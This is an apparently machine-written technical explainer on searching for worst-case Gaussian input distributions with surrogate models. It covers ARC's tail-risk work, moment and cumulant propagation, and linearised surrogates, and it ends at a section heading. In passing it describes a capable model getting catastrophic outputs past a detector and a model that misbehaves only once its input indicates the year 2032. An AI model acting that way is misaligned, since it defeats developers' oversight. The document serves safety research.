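# Finding worst-case input distributions for neural networks with surrogate models

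## Why search for a bad input distribution instead of a bad input?

Worst-case distribution search is a proposed way to find and remove failures of a neural network that are too rare to turn up in testing. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers train it by running it on many examples and adjusting the weights to reduce the average error. A network can have a low average error and still produce a disastrous output on one input in a trillion. The method substitutes a simpler function, the surrogate, for the network and searches for a family of inputs on which the surrogate predicts the most disasters. It then trains the original network on that family.

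Many of the ideas behind the method come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on how to keep AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions.

### The quantity to measure

The target model, M, is the network being examined. It turns an input x into an output M(x). The running example in ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Mark Xu, 2024) is an engineering assistant, where x is a project description and M(x) is the action the assistant suggests. Xu calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. By this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic.

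A second function, the catastrophe detector C, takes the output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. Developers might build C from several language models that investigate each output at length, though a capable enough target model could get some catastrophic outputs past it. The main reason not to leave M unchanged and run C on all its outputs after release is that C may take much longer to run than M, according to *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 ARC post by Eric Neyman and colleagues. Xu adds that in an emergency with no safe fallback, blocking an output could itself be catastrophic.

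Running M and then C gives a single function, f(x) = C(M(x)), which is 1 on the inputs that lead to catastrophe and 0 elsewhere. An input distribution D is a recipe for producing inputs at random. The catastrophe rate on D is the probability that an input from D leads to a catastrophic output:

Pr over x ∼ D of [C(M(x)) = 1] = E over x ∼ D of [f(x)]

The two sides are equal because f takes only the values 0 and 1, so its average is the fraction of ones.

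Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give two reasons to worry about a failure rate as low as one in a trillion. First, a deployed system may process far more inputs than its developers trained it on, which matters if even one catastrophe is too many. Second, the inputs may change after release, by accident or because somebody chooses them maliciously, so that a failure almost absent from training becomes common.

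### What sampling cannot see

The obvious way to measure the rate is to draw N inputs from D, run M and C on each, and count how often the result is 1. This works well when the rate is far above 1/N, but when the rate is far below that, the count is nearly always zero.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that N independent inputs contain no failure is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) for small p. With a billion inputs and a rate of one in a trillion, Np is 0.001, and the test finds no failure 99.9% of the time. A rate a million times lower would almost always give the same result. Wu and Hilton make the same point with rates of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, which a sample of feasible size cannot distinguish. Even if the sample does contain one failure, the estimate of p is imprecise, because its relative error is about 1/√(Np). Estimating p to within 10% takes roughly 100/p inputs. *Estimating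 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton did obtain true values in that range by brute force, but they used very small language models and ran each one about four billion times per input distribution.

A search for bad inputs has to rank candidates by how dangerous they are, and it can't rank two that both score zero.

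Importance sampling is a partial remedy. Statisticians draw inputs from a different distribution on which failures are common, and weight each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the new one. This gives an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate. But there is nothing to weight unless a failure turns up in the new sample. Adversarial training, the standard treatment for rare failures, has the same problem.

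### When nobody can produce the failing input

In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs on which the network fails, add them to the training data, and train until the network no longer fails on them. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) presents this as a min-max problem. In the usual form, the inner step finds the altered input with the highest loss near each training example. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss, so the method depends on the inner step finding a concrete input.

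A search for a bad input can fail even when one exists. A hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles its input in a way that is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If a model fails only on inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, no search will find one in reasonable time. In a talk, Jacob Hilton gives the less exotic example of a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that testers would have to forge documents from 2032 to trigger the failure, and a capable model would probably spot an inconsistency.

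Hilton suggests randomising every detail the testers can't fake, instead of trying to forge one perfect document. For example, the testers don't know who will be president in 2032, so they randomise the name. Nearly all of the resulting documents will be unconvincing, but a few may have every detail right. The testers then have a distribution with a small but positive catastrophe rate, even though they can't identify a single input that fails.

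The argument for searching for a bad distribution is that it is easier than searching for a bad input, though how much easier is debatable. A former ARC researcher argues in the post *Low Probability Estimation* that it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and even harder to predict misbehaviour on it without a specific example in mind. An automatic search avoids some of this guesswork, but only if the distribution has few enough adjustable parameters to be manageable.

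### A cloud of inputs

The Gaussian distribution is the natural candidate. It has two parameters, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and is usually written N(μ, Σ).

If each input consists of two numbers, it can be plotted as a point on graph paper. A few thousand inputs drawn from a Gaussian form an oval cloud, densest in the middle. The mean μ is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance matrix Σ determines its shape. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances, which measure the spread along each axis. The off-diagonal entry measures how far the two numbers rise and fall together, which tilts the oval. Changing μ moves the cloud, and changing Σ stretches or turns it.

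Suppose the search starts from a round cloud centred on zero, with variance 1 in each direction. This is the reference distribution, P, which represents ordinary inputs. If the model fails whenever the first number exceeds 6, the catastrophe rate on P is about one in a billion. Moving the centre three units towards the failures raises the rate to about 1.3 in a thousand. Doubling the standard deviation along that axis instead raises it to exactly the same figure. Tilting the cloud matters when a failure requires two conditions at once. If the model fails only when both numbers exceed 3, the rate is about 1.8 in a million for the round cloud, but close to 1.3 in a thousand for a cloud tilted so far that the two numbers are nearly equal.

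Searching for a distribution also has a mathematical advantage. At a harmless input, f is 0, and it is usually 0 at all the neighbouring inputs too, so a search can't tell which direction leads to failures. The average of f over a Gaussian distribution changes smoothly as the distribution's mean moves, and in the example with the threshold at 6, it rises with every step towards the failures. A search can follow that slope if it can compute it.

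The search also has to restrict which distributions it considers. Without a restriction, the distribution with the highest catastrophe rate is one concentrated on a single failing input, so the search becomes a search for a bad input again, as in early adversarial training. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) states the difference formally. A pointwise attack looks for the worst input within a fixed distance of a given input, while a distributional attack looks for the worst distribution within an allowed set around the data distribution.

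A common measure of how far D is from P is the KL divergence, the average over D of ln(D(x)/P(x)), in nats. Sliding the round cloud by three units gives a divergence of 4.5 nats. Doubling its spread along one axis gives the same catastrophe rate with a divergence of about 0.8 nats. The worst-case distribution, D*, is the one in the allowed set with the highest predicted catastrophe rate.

### Two players and one number

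*Competing with sampling* combines these pieces into a contest between two players. One adjusts D to maximise E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))], and the other adjusts the weights of M to minimise it. Xu had already described the Gaussian version in 2024, which chooses the mean and covariance of the input distribution to maximise the catastrophe probability, then trains M to minimise it. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which D is a finite list of known inputs. Xu notes that this case is of no use here, because if nobody can find a failing input, nobody can write down a finite list with a catastrophe rate above zero.

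ARC treats this as a plan, and Neyman and colleagues call it a starting point. They name two serious gaps: the detector is imperfect, and no one knows how to compute the expectation efficiently when catastrophes are rare. In 2026, ARC wrote that the pipeline still needed, among other things, tools for finding structure in trained networks and a way to handle real-world data. Wu and Hilton tested only the estimation step, on input distributions they fixed in advance. Importance sampling, which looks for failing inputs, gave the best estimates in their experiments, so searching for a concrete bad input should not be dismissed where it can succeed.

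Neyman and colleagues use a simple example to show how anyone could estimate a rate without seeing a failure. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions on the output all hold, and suppose each holds with probability one in a million, independently of the other two. The catastrophe rate is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

It would take around 10¹⁸ samples to find one that meets all three conditions. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes around a million samples, or about three million in total. These figures are orders of magnitude, and a million samples would give only a crude estimate because they yield one hit on average. The product of the three probabilities also shows which changes to D make a catastrophe more likely. If a change doubles the probability of each condition and leaves them independent, the catastrophe rate rises eightfold, and the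 searcher can learn this without ever observing a catastrophe.

All the savings come from assuming independence, and that assumption needs to be justified. *Low Probability Estimation* gives a counterexample in which three properties of a prompt each appear twice in 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three coincide with probability 8 × 10⁻¹², but if they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, about 25 million times higher. Such correlations can exist in real-world inputs, and studying the model alone won't reveal them.

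### Three things called a surrogate

The two-player contest requires the catastrophe rate, and preferably its slope, for each candidate distribution. Sampling from the target model gives zeros, and each run of the detector may be slow. The contest therefore uses a surrogate g, a simpler function that predicts f and is easier to compute or search. The term comes from science and engineering, where researchers use surrogates to emulate slow simulators of physical or biological processes when an analysis needs many runs, as *Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training* (2022) explains. In work on neural networks, the term has three different meanings.

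One kind of surrogate is a simplified copy of the network whose averages can be calculated. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method starts from a particular network's weights and computes an approximate description of the activations layer by layer, without drawing samples. It is more efficient than sampling on wide, untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports demonstrations of low probability estimation and of training on such estimates.

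Another option is a learned predictor of failure. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) describes training a network to classify which inputs lead to the rare event, such as a crash, and using the region it identifies to approximate the true failure region. The predictor can't learn anything from a data set with no failures. It helps if the target model produces a real-valued danger score and the detector reports a catastrophe when that score passes a threshold, because near misses are then informative too. Where no natural score exists, as with jailbreaks of a language model (prompts written to get round its safety training), *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning the shape of the failure region from data.

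"Surrogate" can also mean another network trained on the same task. This is the usual sense in computer security, where attackers cannot see inside the system they want to fool, so they practise on their own network. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses three variants of one network, made by slightly and randomly changing its weights, in the hope that an input that fools all three will also fool the target network. Researchers call it transfer when a weakness in one network carries over to another. Developers who search their own model for failures can see inside it, so their only reason to use a different network would be that it takes less compute or is easier to search.

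Whichever kind they choose, the surrogate will be wrong in places. The surrogate error is the difference f − g between the true outcome and the prediction. It may be small on P, where the developers fitted g, and large elsewhere, and the search moves away from P by design. Worse, it moves towards high predictions, including those that are high only by mistake. So the method needs a check against the target model, and the whole cycle runs as follows:

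1. Choose a reference distribution P and fit the surrogate g to the target model and its detector on P.
2. Starting from P, adjust μ and Σ to raise the catastrophe rate that g predicts, and stop at the worst distribution in the allowed set, D*.
3. Draw inputs from D*, run M and C on them, and compare the observed rate with the predicted one. If the observed rate is still too low for sampling to measure, a clean result here proves little.
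4. Train M to lower the catastrophe rate on D*, either on the failures that turned up in step 3 or by adjusting the weights to push down the estimate itself.
5. Fit the surrogate again, because the old one describes a network that training has since changed, and repeat the search.

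## How can a network's average output be computed without drawing samples?

The search over distributions must recompute the surrogate's average output over a Gaussian N(μ, Σ) every time μ or Σ changes. Calculus can sometimes give an average without sampling. For example, one can estimate the area under a curve by scattering random points and counting how many land below it, but when the integral has a formula, the formula is faster and more accurate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extends this comparison to neural networks.

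A network's average output is much harder to compute exactly than a simple curve's. Kuang and Lin (2026) note in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* that computing a network's output distribution exactly is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for every network is unlikely to exist. But a network is a chain of simple layers, and there are formulas for what a single layer does to a Gaussian. Moment propagation applies these formulas layer by layer, computing the mean and covariance of each layer's activations (the numbers its units output) from those of the layer before.

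*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) places this approach in a broader class of methods. These methods compute how a layer transforms the current distribution, approximate the result with a distribution from a manageable family such as the Gaussians, and then repeat the process for the next layer. Wu warns that such estimates are inexact and often have no provable error bound.

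### Through one layer

A layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) has two parts. The affine part multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, giving y = Wx + b. The activation function then acts on each entry of y separately. The most common one in this work is the ReLU, max(y, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The affine part is easy. If x has mean μ and covariance Σ, then

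mean of y = Wμ + b

covariance of y = WΣWᵀ

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Both formulas are exact for any distribution, and if x is Gaussian then so is y. For example, a unit that adds two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has mean 0 and variance 2. If the two inputs have a covariance of 0.5, the variance of the sum rises to 3.

The ReLU is harder because it cuts off part of the bell curve and piles the missing probability up at zero. Take one unit whose value y is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let φ be the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a given point. The average after the ReLU is

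E[max(y, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the first term vanishes and the second is φ(0), so the average is 0.399. Sending only the mean through the ReLU would have given 0. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083. This is slightly more than the input mean of 1 because the ReLU raises the negative values, about 16% of the total, to zero. With μ = −3 and σ = 1, nearly every sample of the unit's output would be zero, but the formula still gives a positive average of about 0.0004.

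The variance after the ReLU is the average of the squared output, (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ), minus the square of the mean. This gives 0.341 in the first case and 0.751 in the second. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance for the ReLU and several other activation functions in 1999.

The same approach works for a step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Its average is Φ(μ/σ). A catastrophe detector that fires when a danger score exceeds a threshold t is a step function of the score minus t. If the score is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the predicted catastrophe rate is therefore Φ((m − t)/s).

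### How units vary together

The next affine layer mixes the units, so the calculation also needs the covariances between them. Kuang and Lin illustrate this with 100 units that all copy the same standard Gaussian input and are averaged to give the output. The output is identical to the input, so its variance is 1, but treating the units as independent gives a variance of 0.01. A method that Gast and Roth published in 2018 had this weakness because it propagated means and variances but not covariances.

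Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived a general formula for the missing entries. If y_i and y_j are jointly Gaussian and z_i and z_j are their values after the activation function, then

Cov(z_i, z_j) = Σ over k ≥ 1 of (1/k!) · a_k(i) · a_k(j) · Cov(y_i, y_j)^k

Here a_k(i) is the k-th derivative of the average of z_i with respect to μ_i. These derivatives, called Hermite coefficients, are the weights used to write the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, y, y² − 1 for a standard Gaussian. The formula has no cross terms because different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated under that Gaussian.

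For the ReLU, a_1 is Φ(μ/σ) and a_2 is φ(μ/σ)/σ. On average, a ReLU passes on a fraction Φ(μ/σ) of any small change in its input, so the k = 1 term multiplies the input covariance by each unit's fraction. The later terms account for the bend in the function.

Suppose both units have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.5. The k = 1 term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The k = 2 term is ½ × 0.399² × 0.5² ≈ 0.020. These two terms sum to 0.145, which matches the exact covariance to three decimal places.

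Wright and colleagues checked the series against numerical integration for pairs of ReLU units with correlation 0.5 and means between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term, the same as the shortfall in the example, and 0.0004 with four terms. A 2019 approximation they used for comparison was off by as much as 0.116.

Kuang and Lin then removed the need to cut the series short by finding exact, closed-form covariances for the ReLU, the step function, the sine, the Gaussian distribution function Φ, and the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Their formulas also cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the input is Gaussian and the network has one hidden layer of any of these kinds, the resulting mean and covariance are exact. The formulas don't cover the softmax, so they don't cover attention, which language models use to combine information from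 different words.

### Where the Gaussian assumption breaks

From the second hidden layer on, moment propagation treats the previous layer's ReLU outputs as Gaussian. They aren't, since they have a spike at zero and no left tail. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, because each unit sums many of these outputs, and a sum of many weakly dependent quantities tends to be close to Gaussian.

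Small tests support this defence for means and variances. Wright and colleagues built random ReLU networks with four and eight layers, both fully connected and convolutional (the latter reuse the same small set of weights across an image). For each of 200 input distributions, they compared the computed values with estimates from 75,000 samples. The sampled variance was on average between 0.7% and 1.6% higher than the computed one. They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and tested it on images with Gaussian noise added. The average gap was under 1% for all ten output scores. This is some of the best evidence that the method can stay accurate on trained networks, though the network was small and the test covered only means and variances.

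A catastrophe rate depends on the tail of the distribution, where two distributions with the same mean and variance can differ greatly. Kuang and Lin give an example with two units in a row. The first outputs 2 when a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean and variance are both 1. The second fires when the first exceeds 3, which never happens. But a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so moment propagation estimates a failure rate of 2.3% when the true rate is zero.

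The Gaussian approximation can also underestimate how often the detector fires, which is worse for safety. Suppose that ten independent standard Gaussian inputs each pass through a ReLU, the network adds up the results, and the detector fires when the sum exceeds 11.4. The sum has mean 3.99 and standard deviation 1.85, so the threshold is about four standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian exceeds that threshold about 3 times in 100,000. The true rate is about 5 in 10,000, more than fifteen times higher, because a sum of ReLU outputs has a heavier right tail than a Gaussian.

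Kuang and Lin prove that the error is small when the inputs vary little. If the standard deviation of the input falls by a factor of 10, their bound on the error falls by a factor of 10,000. With the cruder method of approximating the network as linear around one point, the error generally falls by only a factor of 100. The proof doesn't cover ReLU networks, because it requires smooth activation functions, or sharp thresholds on the output, because it measures error by averages of smooth functions. The bound is also of limited use to a search that raises the input variance to reach more failures.

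At larger variances, the evidence is experimental. Kuang and Lin drew one network from each of 36 families of random networks and tested each at three levels of input variance. They measured the KL divergence between each method's answer and the Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. At the highest level, the median divergence for the straight-line approximation was about 340 times that for exact moment matching. Moment matching was therefore much more accurate on the mean and covariance, but because the reference was itself a Gaussian, the test didn't measure how close the true output distribution was to Gaussian.

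### Keeping track of the skew

The natural fix is to track more than the mean and covariance. Cumulants are a sequence of statistics that starts with the means (first order) and the covariances (second order). For a single unit, the third-order cumulant measures skew and the fourth-order one measures how heavy the tails are. Groups of units also have joint cumulants, just as pairs have covariances. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

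The exact definition uses averages of products. To find the average of a product, list every way of dividing its factors into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups in each case, and add up the results. For two variables this gives

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

so κ(X, Y) is the ordinary covariance. For three variables it gives

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

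The last term is whatever remains of the average once the means and covariances have explained all they can.

Cumulants of independent quantities add, so the estimate in the ten-ReLU example is easy to correct. Each ReLU output has a third cumulant of 0.326, so their sum has a third cumulant of 3.26. The standard correction for that much skew raises the estimated failure rate from 3 in 100,000 to about 20 in 100,000. The true rate is still two and a half times as high, mainly because the correction leaves out the fourth and higher cumulants.

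Cumulant propagation carries these statistics through a whole network. Christiano and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for arithmetic circuits, and Fischer and colleagues explained in the same year how it applies to MLPs, although they implemented only the version with means and covariances. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the input distribution. For a Gaussian these are μ, Σ and zeros.
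2. At each affine part, multiply every cumulant by the weight matrix, once for each unit it refers to, and add b to the mean. A mean needs one multiplication, a covariance two and a third-order cumulant three. This step introduces no new error.
3. At each activation function, compute the Hermite coefficients for every unit from its current mean and variance. Combine them with the incoming cumulants to get the outgoing ones. The full formula is usually an infinite sum, so the method keeps only the terms that matter most.
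4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output, and read off the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average.

In step 3, keeping only the k = 1 term of the covariance series is accurate for pairs of different units in a wide network with random weights, but not for the variance of a single unit. The covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width (the number of units per layer). At a width of 256 that is about 0.06, and for two ReLU units with mean 0, the k = 2 term is then only 2% of the k = 1 term, so dropping it causes little error. A unit's variance, however, doesn't shrink with width. For a unit with mean 0 and variance 1, the k = 1 term alone gives a variance of 0.25 after the ReLU instead of the correct 0.341.

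*Estimating the expected output* avoids this by computing the cumulants of powers of the activations, such as the square of the ReLU, and deriving the variances from them. This makes the variance exact for a Gaussian input to the ReLU. In tests without this adjustment and without an extra total that the method tracks when the maximum order is odd, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

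### What the maximum order buys

Cumulant propagation can track cumulants only up to a maximum order, K, which the user chooses. Each increase in K reduces the error in a wide enough network but takes more time and memory. A full table of fourth-order cumulants at width 256 would have about 4.3 billion entries, though many are duplicates.

| K | What the method tracks | Squared error falls as | Running time grows as |
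|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means, and one number for the average variance | 1/n | n² |
| 2 | Means and covariances | 1/n² | n³ |
| 3 | Also third-order cumulants, and one number for the fourth order | 1/n³ | n⁴, or n³ in compressed form |
| 4 | Also fourth-order cumulants | 1/n⁴ | n⁵, or n⁴ in compressed form |

The compressed form stores the highest-order table as a product of smaller pieces. It gives the same answer and is faster when the network is wide enough.

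Running one sample through the network takes time proportional to n², and covariance propagation (K = 2) takes about as long as running a number of samples proportional to n. In that time, sampling would achieve a squared error of about 1/n, while covariance propagation achieves about 1/n². *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that, if the depth is fixed and the required squared error is no larger than about 1/n², the compressed method reaches it a factor of n faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the researchers expect it to extend to others such as the ReLU.

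The theorem also implies that, in a wide random network, the terms Wright and colleagues drop are smaller than the error from assuming a Gaussian, so Kuang and Lin's exact covariance formulas would make little difference there. They should matter more in narrow networks, or where units are strongly correlated.

### Tests on random networks

The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They drew the weights at random, left the networks untrained, and used inputs from a standard Gaussian, N(0, I). They tried K from 1 to 4 and averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random seeds. To find the true averages, they used about 17 billion samples, far more than the compute budget of any compared method allowed.

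They then compared the compressed method's error with that of sampling, using the same number of arithmetic operations for both. At width 256, the compressed method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller with 2 hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times smaller with 4. With 8 hidden layers, sampling did better once K reached 4. Sampling at evenly spread points instead of random ones improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

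The method is less accurate on deeper networks because each layer adds its own approximation error. In the experiments, the squared error grew roughly as the number of layers to the power K, so at K = 4, doubling the depth multiplies it by about 16. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth, because sampling runs the real network. The researchers believe that a method without samples could also avoid this growth, but they don't have one. In narrow networks, a higher K can give a worse answer than a lower one.

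The method generally did somewhat less well when measured by running time on actual hardware than by number of arithmetic operations, though it still beat sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers. The researchers attribute this largely to a few inefficient parts of their code.

### Tests on rare events

The search needs to estimate a very small probability, so accuracy on ordinary averages is not enough. The researchers therefore took networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256 and replaced the last ReLU with a detector that fires when its input exceeds 3. They ran the compressed method with K = 3 on 205 random networks, which they sorted by the true probability of firing.

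Sampling with a similar number of operations could draw N = 5,695 samples, so 1/N is about 2 in 10,000. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. It remained the best method until the probability was almost 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method was much better than always guessing zero.

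Two baselines help explain the improvement. The first used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the detector's input, then assumed a Gaussian tail. It did about as well as using cumulant propagation to find the mean and variance, so most of the error in this approach came from the assumed Gaussian shape. The second also estimated the third cumulant from samples. It did better than the first, but cumulant propagation did better still, which suggests that it computes the third cumulant more accurately than a few thousand samples can.

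For catastrophe rates, then, moment propagation alone is probably too crude, and K = 3 is a sensible minimum. But a rate of one in a trillion is still more than 10,000 times lower than the smallest probabilities at which the method had an advantage. The search reduces this problem as it moves towards distributions where failures are more common, but it must start from the reference distribution, where the estimates may be little better than guesses.

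### From random networks to real ones

The strongest results all concern random weights, inputs with a known formula and a fixed depth. The networks people want to check for catastrophes have trained weights, and training selects weights for their combined effect. Units may then be strongly correlated, and the reason for expecting higher cumulants to be small no longer applies. The researchers suggest separating the weights into a structured part selected by training and a random remainder. They leave the details to future work and expect that finding the structured part would require a record of the training run.

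Developers usually have a large collection of real inputs but no formula for the distribution that produced them, so they have no exact cumulants to start from. They can replace the data with a Gaussian, whose cumulants are known, but the result is then the network's average output over the Gaussian rather than over the real inputs.

A Gaussian other than N(0, I) is easier to handle. Any input from N(μ, Σ) can be written as μ + Az, where z is standard Gaussian and AAᵀ = Σ. The affine part of the first layer then becomes

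W(μ + Az) + b = (WA)z + (Wμ + b)

so the calculation is the same as before with a different weight matrix and a different constant. But a search that chooses μ and A is also choosing the first layer of this modified network, and the theorem assumes that nobody has chosen the weights.

ARC's matching sampling principle is a broader conjecture about which networks allow this kind of calculation. Roughly, for any type of network there should be a mechanistic method that estimates the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same amount of time. A mechanistic method deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from observed outputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but covariance propagation qualifies. The method may also use an explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights and needn't make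 sense to a human.

An explanation could give an accurate estimate just by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC's full version of the principle gives the network an extra input, called the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts. ARC hopes that a method that meets this standard in every case would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

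The principle is unproven, and the word "random" limits what it guarantees. If the context described the input distribution, a method could satisfy the principle by being accurate for almost every distribution, yet be badly wrong for a few. A search for the highest estimate is likely to find those few, so even a proof of the principle wouldn't make the search reliable.

### A slope to follow

These calculations also provide the gradient needed to search for a worst-case distribution. Each step is differentiable as long as the variances stay above zero, so a computer can apply the chain rule from the output back to the input, as in network training, and find how the estimate changes with every entry of μ and Σ at once.

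For a single ReLU unit, the average output rises at a rate of Φ(μ/σ) per unit of μ and φ(μ/σ) per unit of σ. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, these slopes are 0.5 and 0.399.

For a detector with threshold t, the predicted rate Φ((m − t)/s) has slope φ((m − t)/s)/s with respect to the mean danger score m. In the earlier example of a standard Gaussian score that fails above 6, the rate is about one in a billion and the slope is about six in a billion. The slope is large compared with the rate, and raising the mean by 0.1 increases the rate by about 84%.

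Wu found a related benefit in a small recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time. Accuracy measured on samples stays constant under small changes to the network's weights and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A calculated estimate of the accuracy has a nonzero gradient, and training on it often gave better results than training on cross-entropy, the usual smooth substitute. ARC's researchers have also used cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate another one. Both used gradients to adjust the weights, whereas a search would use them to adjust the input distribution, which ARC's experiments held fixed at N(0, I).

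Following the slope can also lead a search towards the surrogate's mistakes, as Kuang and Lin's two-unit network shows. Moment propagation predicts that this network will fail 2.3% of the time when the input has mean 0 and variance 1. If a search keeps the variance at 1 and follows the slope, it will move the mean to about 0.7, where the predicted rate reaches 4.2%, even though the true rate is zero throughout.

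## What can serve as the surrogate, and what does each kind lose?

Moment propagation keeps all the target model's layers and simplifies the distribution that passes through them. The alternative is to replace the network with a function simple enough that its average over N(μ, Σ) can be computed with few or no approximations. Most of the error then comes from the mismatch between this function and the network, rather than from computing the average.

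These surrogates usually predict the danger score, which the detector's threshold t turns into a 0 or a 1.

### Keeping the bends of one layer

A ReLU network is a straight-line function except where its units switch on or off. In 2020, Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, removed these bends from every layer but one. They chose one ReLU layer and replaced everything before it with a straight-line approximation, Ax + c₁, whose slopes match the network's at a chosen input. They did the same to everything after it, which gives

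M(x) ≈ B max(Ax + c₁, 0) + c₂

This surrogate has one hidden layer, so its mean can be computed exactly for any Gaussian input by applying the ReLU formula to each unit, multiplying by B and adding c₂. The variance also has a formula, but the version used in the experiments contains an infinite series, which was cut to five terms in most of them. Neither formula gives the tail of the output distribution, so estimating a catastrophe rate still requires an assumption about that distribution's shape.

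The method leaves open which layer to keep and where to take the slopes. The researchers tested both choices on LeNet, a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, by measuring the distance between its output scores and the approximation's on a noisy image. At the lowest noise level, the error was 0.024 when they kept the first layer's bends and 0.033 when they kept those of the second or third. Quadrupling the noise roughly quadrupled the errors. Keeping an early layer is somewhat more accurate, but early convolutional layers have many more units and need more memory, so the researchers mostly kept the last ReLU layer.

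The point where the slopes are taken matters more. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the researchers first linearised around each test image. The computed means differed from estimates based on 10,000 samples by about 2% on average, and the variances by 2.5%. To save time, they then reused the slopes from the nearest of 250 representative images, and the differences rose to 52% for the means and 21% for the variances. A search that moves μ would therefore have to linearise again as μ changes.

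Linearisation also leaves out any ReLU that is off at the chosen input, because its slope there is zero, and more frequent updates may not fix this. If a catastrophe depends on a unit in a linearised layer that stays off for ordinary inputs, the surrogate has no slope leading towards the catastrophe. Moment propagation would give the same unit a small positive average output, which a search can follow. Two-stage linearisation is now mainly of historical interest because better formulas for moment propagation exist, although Alfadly and colleagues also used it to design Gaussian noise that fools a classifier.

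### The average of a quadratic

A quadratic function has the form

q(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c

where A is a symmetric matrix that describes how pairs of inputs act together. To find its average, write x = μ + δ, where δ has mean zero and covariance Σ. Substituting gives

q(x) = μᵀAμ + 2μᵀAδ + δᵀAδ + bᵀμ + bᵀδ + c

The two terms with a single δ average to zero. The term δᵀAδ is the sum of A_ij δ_i δ_j over all pairs i and j, and the average of δ_i δ_j is Σ_ij. The sum of A_ij Σ_ij over all pairs equals the trace of AΣ, the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. The result is

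E[q(x)] = tr(AΣ) + μᵀAμ + bᵀμ + c

This is exact for any distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, Gaussian or not. Suppose the danger score is the product of two inputs with means 1 and 2 and a covariance of 0.5. Then A has zeros on its diagonal and ½ elsewhere, tr(AΣ) is 0.5, μᵀAμ is 2, and the average score is 2.5. The slope of the average score is 2Aμ + b with respect to the mean and A with respect to the covariance.

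If the input is Gaussian, the catastrophe rate can also be computed. A change of axes turns q into a weighted sum of squares of independent Gaussians, plus a linear term, and a standard numerical integral in one variable gives the probability that this sum exceeds t. This avoids assuming that the output is Gaussian, which can give a badly wrong rate. For example, if the score is x², where x is a standard Gaussian, and the threshold is 36, the true rate is the probability that x lies beyond 6 in either direction, about 2 in a billion. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as x² would put the rate at about 10⁻¹³⁵.

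### Fitting a polynomial to a network

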